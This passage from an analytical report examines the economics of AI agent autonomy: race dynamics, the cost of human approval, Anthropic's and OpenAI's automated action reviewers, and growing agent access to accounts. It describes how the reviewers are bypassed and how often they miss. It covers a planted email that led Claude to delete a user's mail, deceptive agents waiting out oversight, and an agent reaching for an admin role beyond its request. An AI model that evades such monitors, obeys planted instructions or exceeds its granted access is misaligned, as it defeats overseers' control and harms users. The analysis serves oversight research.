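If each rival has a 40% chance of taking the whole market during that year, waiting is worth 27 with one rival, about 16 with two, and just under 10 with three. With three rivals, the company therefore launches now and accepts an even chance of losing 80. In a crowded enough market, companies would launch almost as soon as they expected to make any profit on average.

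Competition can also make companies wait longer. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found one equilibrium in which competition reduces the value of waiting and one company invests before the other. In another, both wait longer than a company without a rival would. A company might delay like this if it expects its investment to set off a race.

### How fast adoption should be

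Companies can also move too fast when they have no rivals. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied an economy that can adopt a promising technology one sector at a time. The technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one is to come, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up later.

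Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will come. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Under their learning rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower for a faster-growing technology because the possible damage grows with the technology, while a short delay loses only a small part of a very large future benefit.

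Companies in the model adopt sooner than this because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if they barely use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, which generally favors faster adoption. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 4 in each. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but reveals whether the AI is harmful. If people can then withdraw a harmful AI, the second period is worth 0.63 on average after a 10% discount.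 This outweighs the first-period loss, so adopting at once is worthwhile.

If companies can't withdraw AI after adopting it, adopting at once has a total value of −0.38. Partial adoption can be best in such cases. With the chance of harm at 20%, the best start would be to adopt AI in about 69% of its possible uses and see what happens. An agent that answers routine email is probably easier to withdraw than one that has spent years taking over a company's records and payments.

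Gans's argument therefore supports running early trials more than skipping them. If a rival's launch pushes a company to expand before its first results arrive, the company takes the risk of early use without learning from it.

### What could hold rivals back

Companies usually compete over more than one release. In the prisoner's dilemma with *L* at 80, a company gains 9 by skipping a trial alone. If its rival responds by skipping every later trial, both lose 6 on each later release. Restraint is then worthwhile if the company values each release at least 60% as much as the one before it. If the rival takes three releases to notice, that threshold rises to about 84%. If a single release decides the whole market, the threat of retaliation can't deter skipping, because the rival has no later chance to retaliate.

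A more detailed version comes from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two companies choose how fast to advance, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster can strike only while the leading company is ahead of safety research. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. If the rate at which disasters strike, *λ*, is constant whenever the leader is ahead, there are three cases:

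- **λ below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).** Racing is an equilibrium, and keeping pace with safety research forever is not.
- **λ between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.** Both racing and keeping pace are equilibria.
- **λ above (1 − *g*)*α*.** Keeping pace is an equilibrium, and always racing is not.

With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so restraint becomes possible at lower levels of danger. But this counts only the companies' own lost profits and assumes that they know the risk. A company that wrongly thinks the danger is small will presumably race.

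Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but the effect depends on what the companies learn. A company has reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, and reason to stop if it sees that the rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, when each company is unsure whether its rival would ever stop, faster news can tempt each to keep going until it has seen the other stop.

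Reputation can help in two ways. If customers would abandon a company after a failure, that could raise *L* from 80 to 130, and the company would keep its trial stage even against a rival that skips. A reputation for never skipping trials also helps, because it keeps a rival from putting the chance that the company will skip at 40% or more. Both effects depend on outsiders knowing about the company's failures and trials.

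Regulators could change the payoffs directly. At *L* = 80, if the fine for skipping the stage is more than 9, a company does better to keep it, whatever its rival does. If both companies expect the fine to be enforced, neither skips the stage and neither pays. For technologies whose risks differ by sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on each sector or, where those are impractical, a *regulatory sandbox* that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk ones wait.

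*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes the closest thing to a legal requirement to scale up gradually. A regulator caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, whether from use or from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no other rule gives a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has privately learned. The regulator must still be able to see how far the company has scaled up and to stop it.

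Finally, the prize for winning may be smaller than the racers think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing toward AGI (AI that matches people across most work), and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to favor a moratorium on superintelligence. If several companies can make good money selling similar agents, as Hanson expects, a company that comes second loses some sales but not its whole business. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving enmity between two teams that know each other's capabilities cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. However, companies act on what they believe about the prize, and a mistaken belief that the winner takes everything is enough to start a race.

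### Handing over control in small steps

Competition can also be dangerous when nobody skips a step. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will shape AI agents because they vary, later versions keep many of their traits, and some versions spread more than others. In his fictional scenario, overseers check an agent's work carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, they stop because checking is inefficient. An agent that has written good advertisements for a year gets a vaguer goal, then a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to give their agents this much freedom lose to competitors that do.

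Hendrycks expects this competition to favor agents with bad traits. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. The most successful agents would then be deceptive and power-seeking even if no one wanted them to be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds the example of agents helping to develop smarter successors that people understand less well.

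This argument seems too pessimistic about traits that buyers can see, since customers can drop agents they know to be dishonest. It is much stronger for hidden misconduct, as with the taxi-scheduling agent that copies passengers' addresses. A clean record can also lead people to remove the checks that would have revealed an agent that was waiting to misbehave.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that can arise without any agent seeking power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI takes over more of this work, people have less influence, and any company or country that holds back loses out to its competitors. The paper compares this with an earlier scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems." In that scenario,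 institutions automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with others that have automated.

In the rental business, this might start when plumbers' booking agents favor landlords' agents because those agents reply within seconds. A landlord who still answers her own phone now waits days for a repair, so she gets an agent too. Later the agents settle prices and choose suppliers among themselves, and she can no longer follow why her costs have changed. Each step was small and visible, she had months to think about it, and no agent stole anything or disobeyed her. But if she gave up her agent now, her tenants would be left without hot water while she waited for repairs.

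Growth in autonomy can therefore be gradual and still unsafe. Small steps help people catch an agent that misbehaves, but here the agent may not be misbehaving, and a company that sees the problem can't fix it alone without losing business. Slower steps would give people more time to agree on a common rule but wouldn't remove the need for one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose control. A financial crash, a public backlash, or a law that keeps certain decisions with people could interrupt it. But any pause would have to apply to the companies' rivals too, or the pressure to hand more decisions to AI would return as soon as one of them resumed.

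## How the cost of human review removes approval steps

Apart from competition, a company might stop checking its agents because checking takes money and time, and it takes up a larger share of both as agents improve.

### Twenty seconds per approval

If a software-writing agent performs 60 actions an hour and a person takes 20 seconds to approve each one, that person spends 20 minutes of every hour on approvals. Ten such agents would need 200 minutes of approvals an hour, which would occupy more than three people full-time.

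Approvals also slow the agent down. If an agent works for an hour on a job of 60 actions and waits another 20 minutes for approvals, dropping the approvals would save a quarter of the time. A model ten times faster would do the same work in six minutes but still wait 20, so dropping the approvals would save more than three quarters of the time.

Cheaper models have a similar effect on the bill. Suppose the reviewer costs $60 an hour, the agent costs $5 an hour, and each hour of the agent's work needs 20 minutes of review. That hour then costs $25, of which $20 is review. If the price of the model falls by 90%, the total falls only to $20.50, and review makes up 98% of it. The buyer could save much more by reviewing less than the cheaper model saved.

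Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general theory on this difference. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but checking it takes human time, which limits how far the cost of checking can fall. They expect companies to deploy more and more unchecked work, because each company keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. They also think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a person can check the results in seconds.

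Before giving up on review, a company can reduce its cost in several ways, such as having reviewers read faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people to approve or deny 18 actions by an everyday assistant. They took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action. Even at that speed, approving the actions of ten agents would take 79 minutes for each hour they work.

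A company can also run the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can work freely but must ask before reaching anything outside. Anthropic says a sandbox cut permission prompts in its coding agent Claude Code by 84%, according to InfoQ (2026). A cut that size would reduce the 200 minutes to 32. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and work that needs the internet or the rest of the computer can't be done entirely inside it.

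Or people can stop approving actions one by one. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, says in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that he usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. At the rates above, four sessions would need 80 minutes of approvals an hour, so he could not approve every action. He goes back to checking each step when the work affects other teams, such as when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him.

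### What users did with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how users handle this. Its data from Claude Code covered whole sessions, but only for one product that people mostly use for programming. Its data from the public API, which other companies use to build their own products on Claude, covered thousands of customers but showed only separate tool calls (single uses of a tool). Claude classified the data, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of it.

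Researchers measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

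The rise in turn length was smooth across model releases. If capability alone had set the length, each release should have brought a sudden increase. Anthropic suggests that regular users came to trust the tool, gave it more ambitious work and benefited from steady improvements to the product. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that the longest turns lengthened again with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

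Turn length is a rough guide to autonomy, because a faster model shortens turns without any added supervision and a model that hangs lengthens them. The approval settings are more direct evidence. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

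Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That's probably partly right, but an interruption isn't a very good substitute for an approval, because a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone can stop it. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

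It is also hard to know how much of the change is due to trust. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people who keep clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and that software shouldn't take their clicks to mean they want less control.

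Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did so more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when an agent is unsure what the user wants, but they don't protect against one that understands the request and deliberately does something else.

Of almost a million tool calls in the API data, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But human involvement was lower for complex goals (67% of calls) than for the simplest (87%). The researchers treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude, which labeled the calls, sometimes labeled a person as involved when there was none. Some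 customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the calls, including several of the riskiest, were probably tests.

At a rate of 0.8%, ten agents that together perform 600 actions an hour would take about five irreversible ones, which a person could approve in under two minutes. Nearly all the time people spend on approvals therefore goes to actions they could undo. However, it is difficult to identify the irreversible actions before they happen.

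### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that the deployment overhang is significant, partly because turn lengths rose smoothly as users kept finding more for existing models to do between releases. It also cites its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

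A third comparison is weaker. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since an agent might need much less time than a person for the same task.

None of this shows what an agent would do if it had a chance to cause harm, so a large overhang is no evidence that more autonomy would be safe. But the overhang does make a jump in autonomy easier, since a company only has to change a setting.

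### How the rules changed

Claude Code originally read files freely but asked before nearly every file change and command. Users who found this tiresome could turn off all the prompts with an option called "dangerously skip permissions," and many did, although Anthropic recommended it only for isolated environments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, including some of the same 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so anyone approving it could hardly have known what would happen.

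Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which a second model, instead of the user, approves or blocks actions. Anthropic released the mode to users in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode opens as a preview on the Team plan |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users can turn it on |
| August 14 | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
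| October 22 | Anthropic announces that it will become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave users a week's notice of the August change, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the change on the day it took effect. Auto mode stayed optional at first for large companies on the Enterprise plan and for people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider. Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode the default for these users too within about a month.

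### What the classifier does

The second model is a *classifier*, which sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March. Many actions skip this check. The agent can freely read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, where programmers can usually undo a change. The classifier checks commands, downloads and changes elsewhere on the computer.

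The automated check works in two stages. A quick filter gives only a yes or no on each action and leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons before deciding. It applies more than twenty rules against things like destroying data, sending private files outside the company and switching off security logs, and it considers whether the user authorized the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a whole batch of them from a shared server.

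The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, since these may contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it appears to contain an attempt at *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants text to take control of an agent.

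When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode brings back a human. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

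The second stage exists to avoid annoying people. In tests on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls, Anthropic found that the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. For ten agents taking a total of 600 actions an hour, that means about 51 wrong blocks an hour with the filter alone and two or three with both stages. But the full system also missed more of the 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, 17% compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

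In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a great improvement over skipping all prompts, but arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action. By August, Anthropic was arguing instead that few people check every action carefully.

### The evidence for the new default

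Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, ran or commissioned these tests and had a commercial reason to want the result. It reported that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans submitted about 25% more code changes.

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, which suggests that they read plans much more carefully than individual commands.

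A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed.

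Long sessions made the testers worse at refusing dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed the same. An agent that performs 60 actions an hour and asks for approval each time reaches 50 prompts in less than an hour.

The testers were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so people protecting their own code would presumably do better. Yan's study gives some idea of how much better people can do. In it, non-programmers supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. But they saw few prompts, in plain language, and more than a third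 deserved a refusal, none of which is true of real coding sessions.

Inattention also raises the cost of stopping each dangerous request. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each approval takes 20 seconds, reviewers who catch 60% of the dangerous ones spend about nine hours for each one they stop, or roughly $560 at $60 an hour. At a 13.6% catch rate, each one takes 41 hours and costs about $2,450. As people face more prompts, each approval becomes less valuable, and removing the approval step entirely becomes easier to justify.

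Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had already been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

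This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged one manual session in 1,000 but five auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would occur in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 12 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would be twice as dangerous per session, but the published figures would be the same.

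Two outside companies tested deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that worked. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks off, so the result is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance to these particular attacks and tells us very little about the classifier.

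### Doubts about the automatic reviewer

In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out and that auto mode is better than asking them to keep clicking. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

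The classifier's 11% miss rate matters more as people run more agents. Suppose one person reviewed every action of three agents and missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, as the testers did. The classifier misses about an eighth as many. If the person now runs 24 agents in auto mode, and each attempts dangerous commands at the same rate, roughly as many get through as before. A company that used the time saved on approvals to run 50 agents would let through about twice as many.

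Less than two weeks after the default changed, Willison (2026) described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* how the security researcher Johann Rehberger had bypassed auto mode. Rehberger reported that the attack worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked it from doing so. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no access to valuable credentials, to limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

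Anthropic gives similar advice, still telling users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The disagreement is over what ordinary users should rely on when they don't. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often make people choose between too many prompts and a model reviewer they may have little or no control over, even though researchers have proposed permission systems that enforce fixed rules with less effort from the user.

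Yan tested one such alternative, with disappointing results. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, so people seem to want the final say much more than they want to use it. Participants who set rules blocked less overreach than people who had set none.

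Tired human reviewers overlook different things on different days, but a flaw in a classifier affects every session that uses it. For this reason, Catalini and colleagues worry about using AI systems to check other AI systems, since both may share the same blind spots and give their owners false confidence. This is a particular problem for the argument from small opportunities, because an agent that has learned what the classifier overlooks could behave well everywhere else, and its record would look clean.

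### The same change at OpenAI

OpenAI released a similar mode, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex about a month after Anthropic's preview. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and Full Access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. The approvals pushed people toward Full Access or very broad rules. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python," which lets an agent run almost any program it can write.

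With Auto-review, Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions from its own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way forward after four of those rejections, and it stopped to ask a person three times. The old rules would have required 720 approvals. OpenAI says sessions generally stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

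OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the mode "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," because the sandbox keeps the same limits. Although the permissions don't change, exposure can still rise considerably because an agent that used to stop every few minutes for approval can now work through the night.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted, close to the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier. Unlike that classifier, it receives the agent's messages to the user and the results of its tools, which give it more context but could also mislead it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say it isn't a defense against a scheming model. Such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. OpenAI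 relies on other monitoring for such cases.

Both companies gave tired users and constant interruptions as reasons for the change, so the burden of review might have led to it even without a rival. There was certainly competition by August, when Anthropic published its prompt injection results beside worse ones for Codex.

### Gradual habits and a sudden default

Claude Code users had been loosening their own controls for months before the August switch. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

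Anthropic could see in its data that these habits grew steadily across users, but the change was less gradual for an individual. Someone who turns off the approval prompts goes from approving every command to approving none in a single step. The average is smooth only because people do this on different days.

With the new default, many people took that step on the same day. On August 13, a new user's agent asked before almost every command, but from August 14 it could work for hours and might never ask. Anthropic had staged the release by making auto mode optional for almost five months first. If its figures are even roughly right, the classifier stops more dangerous commands than the tired people it replaced. Moving to auto mode would also restore some checks for people who had bypassed them all.

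But the switch to auto mode was automatic only for people who had never chosen a setting. Those who had chosen another default got at most a one-time prompt suggesting the change, and a fixed setting stayed as it was. The new default therefore reached people who were still approving actions by hand more reliably than people who had stopped checking. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, noted in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* that most companies' governance documents still name a human as the approver.

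The October extension went further beyond the evidence. Anthropic said the lessons from Claude Code had improved auto mode in all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. Many users of its other apps don't program and will have agents handle their email or travel bookings. In Yan's study, an automatic reviewer for work like this flagged all seven overreaching actions and sent them to a person for a decision. Participants approved them 46% of the time.

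## How agents were given tools, accounts and credentials

When an agent acts without approval, the damage it can do depends on what it can access. In early 2023 a typical chatbot could only produce text, and a person decided what to do with it. By mid-2026, companies and independent programmers had connected models to browsers, mailboxes, databases and payment systems.

| Product and launch date | New access | First users | Approval | Wider release |
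|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | Web pages, outside services, a sandbox for code | A small group, partly from a waitlist | Users chose which plugins to turn on | All Plus subscribers after about eight weeks |
| Auto-GPT, March 2023 | The web, and files and programs on the user's computer | Anyone | Each action, unless the user switched this off | Immediate |
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | The screen, mouse and keyboard of a computer | All developers using Anthropic's API | Up to the developer | Immediate |
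| Model Context Protocol, November 2024 | Any data or software with a suitable connector | Developers and users of Claude's desktop app | Depends on the application | Immediate |
| Operator, January 2025 | Websites, through a browser on OpenAI's computers | Pro subscribers in the United States | Before orders and emails | Plus and Team after six months, inside ChatGPT agent |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The same, plus connected email and files | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | Before purchases and similar actions | Enterprise and Edu after three weeks |
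| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Websites where the user is already logged in | 1,000 Max subscribers | Before publishing, buying or sharing personal data | All Max subscribers after three months, all paid plans after four |
| OpenClaw, November 2025 | Nearly everything on the user's computer | Anyone | None for commands by default | Immediate |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Connected apps and files, on a schedule or trigger | Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers | Before important actions | Plus and Business next |

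### From reading to clicking

The first tools OpenAI gave ChatGPT were limited. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), ChatGPT's new browser could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and the code it wrote ran in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI released plugins gradually, partly because testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails. Torres (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Plus Users Gear up for Unprecedented Access to 70+ Plug-Ins* that plugins opened to all Plus subscribers in mid-May.

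Customers showed little interest in plugins. By June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said that they had not yet found a market (Willison, 2023). Willison used the browser and the code sandbox daily but none of the plugins from other companies, and he quoted another programmer who found that a few clicks on the website were often easier than using a plugin. One unpopular product is weak evidence, but it suggests a gap in Christiano's argument that markets fill in the intermediate steps, because an agent with very little access may not be worth buying.

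A week after OpenAI announced plugins, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models pursue a goal through a chain of actions on the user's own computer. By default it required the user's approval before each action, but a "continuous mode" removed that requirement. OpenAI could release its own product in stages, but it had no such control over what other people built on its models. Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops, so its wide access did little harm, but the same access would be much riskier with a better model.

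Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced that Claude could look at a screen, move the cursor and type. With this general skill in place of purpose-built tools, it could in principle use any program a person could. Working from screenshots alone, it completed only 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. Anthropic advised developers to start with low-risk tasks and said it was releasing the feature early to get feedback. Willison's *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) pointed out that the developer supplies the computer. It could be an empty virtual machine or a laptop full of company files.

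The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other software, made it much easier to give agents new access. A program called an MCP server offers an agent a set of tools, such as searching a folder or sending a message. With a common standard, programmers can connect ten AI applications to 50 services by writing about 60 pieces of software, one for each application and each service, instead of 500 separate connections. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) came with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems.

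### One login at a time

Operator started with no access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how the user took over the browser to enter a password or card number, during which Operator took no screenshots. The user had to supervise it closely on email and financial sites, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse banking transactions. A user who wanted Operator to order groceries logged it in to only the grocery site. This was close to a gradual increase in access, partly because OpenAI gave the agent a separate browser.

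ChatGPT agent kept most of these rules but could also read a user's email and calendar through connectors. The user still had to log in before it could act on those sites. Logins could last between tasks, so access could build up until the user cleared it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the agent's wider tools and larger user base made its overall risk higher than Operator's.

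OpenAI expanded availability of ChatGPT agent faster than it had for Operator, even though the newer agent had more access. Operator took 25 weeks to get beyond Pro subscribers. ChatGPT agent reached Pro, Plus and Team subscribers within days, and OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), record that it reached Enterprise and Edu plans 22 days after launch. OpenAI had learned from six months of Operator by then, so some of the shorter wait was reasonable, but Operator's users had not tested the new connectors.

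### A request to sort email

Suppose the woman with thirty apartments asks an assistant to sort about 40 new emails a day into folders for repairs, rent and viewings. The quickest way to set this up is to let the assistant use her own login.

The assistant can now read ten years of her messages, including tenants' bank details and copies of their passports. It can write to anyone in her name, delete everything, or set up a rule that forwards all her future mail to a stranger, a feature she has never used and may not know exists. It can also get into many of her other accounts by resetting the passwords through email, unless they require a second check.

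An email service checks only that the login is valid, and a valid login covers everything the account can do. Access therefore tends to grow in large steps. People designed accounts for human users, who mostly use a small part of what they are allowed to do and can go to prison for abusing the rest. An agent that works under someone's account gets all of that account's access at once, however slowly its developer released the agent.

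Anthropic tested a nearly identical case in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Testers planted an email that posed as a message from the user's employer and asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene." While working through the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic then added defenses that stopped this attack by making Claude recognize it. A login without permission to delete anything would have stopped the attack even if Claude hadn't recognized it.

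*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a similar example, an agent that sorts email, to explain what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta." An agent is especially dangerous when it can see private data, read material from strangers and send information out, and the email sorter does all three. The Forum suggests letting such an agent process mail only from trusted senders, limiting which parts of the inbox it sees, or letting it write only to approved addresses.

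Limiting the assistant to trusted senders wouldn't suit a landlord, because new tenants are usually strangers. The assistant doesn't need to send mail in order to sort it, but the standard Gmail permission that lets a program relabel messages also lets it read and send them. To block sending, someone would have to put another program between the assistant and the mailbox to pass on only the permitted requests. The planted email could still have worked unless that program also blocked deletion.

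### What narrower access costs

The most thorough solution is to give the agent its own identity. The landlord could open a separate account for repairs and forward only the relevant messages to it. The agent would start with no access, and she would add it piece by piece. The account's records would distinguish the agent's actions from hers, and she could close the account without locking herself out of her own.

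Giving an agent its own access to one mailbox might take an hour and perhaps cost a small monthly fee. If an office assistant agent uses twelve systems, and a colleague needs 20 minutes to request, approve and test access to each, the setup takes four hours, while letting the agent log in as an existing employee takes a minute. A company with a thousand employees can design the setup once and reuse it, which a freelancer can't do.

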